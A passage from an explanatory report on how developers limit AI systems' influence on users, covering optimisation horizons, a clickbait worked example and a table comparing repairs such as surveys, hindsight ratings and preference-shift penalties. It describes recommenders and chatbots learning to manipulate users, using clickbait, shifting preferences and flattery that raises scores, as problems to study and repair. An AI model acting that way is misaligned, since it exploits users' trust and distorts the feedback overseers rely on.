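Developers can also limit influence by changing the *optimisation horizon*, the number of future steps whose rewards count in training. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues explain why earlier researchers had disagreed about whether a short horizon is safer. Shortening it has three effects:

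- The system can't learn influence that takes more steps than the horizon allows.
- Influence that costs reward at first may no longer have time to pay off.
- The system ignores long-term costs that would otherwise have discouraged it.

The third effect can create an incentive that a longer horizon would remove. Suppose an honest headline earns a reward of 2 on every visit. Clickbait earns 3 on the first visit but only 1.5 on each later visit, because the user is now less trusting. The last column shows whether a system with the same horizon would convert Bob.

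| Steps that count | Clickbait | Honest headlines | Uses clickbait? | Converts Bob? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | yes | no |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4 | yes | no |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | equally good | yes |
| 4 | 7.5 | 8 | no | yes |

None of these horizons reliably prevents both problems. Clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

A short horizon also rules out useful influence. A tutoring system rewarded only for its next reply gets no credit for an explanation that helps the student a week later. A short horizon doesn't prevent all changes in users, either. In the 2022 simulation, even the short-horizon recommender moved people away from their original preferences, though less than the long-horizon one did. Nor does a short training horizon stop a company from selecting for influence through long A/B tests.

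### Matching repairs to faults

Of these methods, hindsight ratings have the strongest evidence on language models, because a chatbot trained on them gave real people better results. But the task was shopping, where outcomes were easy to check. The survey method has the best evidence from a live product, though not from a chatbot. A company could combine the two by sending a survey a week later, which might reveal both false claims and impulsive choices that users regret, but even fewer users would answer.

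| Repair | Random noise | Output-dependent error | Influence on the user | Impulsive action | Evidence on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys with predicted answers | Helps by pooling many answers | Helps in part, but flattery can raise survey scores too | Doesn't help, because the changed user answers | Helps if users admit regret | Studies from 2025 and 2026 predict satisfaction but don't train on it |
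| Value anchored to one trusted signal | Helps by combining signals | Helps if the output doesn't distort the anchor | Doesn't help | Helps only if users press the button after an impulse | None; the test used Twitter notifications |
| Ratings after the outcome | Makes it worse, because there are fewer ratings | Helps most where users can check the outcome | Exposes false claims, but not lasting changes of mind | Should help, but untested | Trained chatbots in 2025; a small field study in 2026 only measured opinions |
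| Penalties on preference shifts | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Helps in simulation | Doesn't help, because impulses count as preferences | None; a 2026 trial penalised habits in responses instead |
| Shorter horizon | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Prevents slow influence only | Can make it worse, as with clickbait | Theory and worked examples only |
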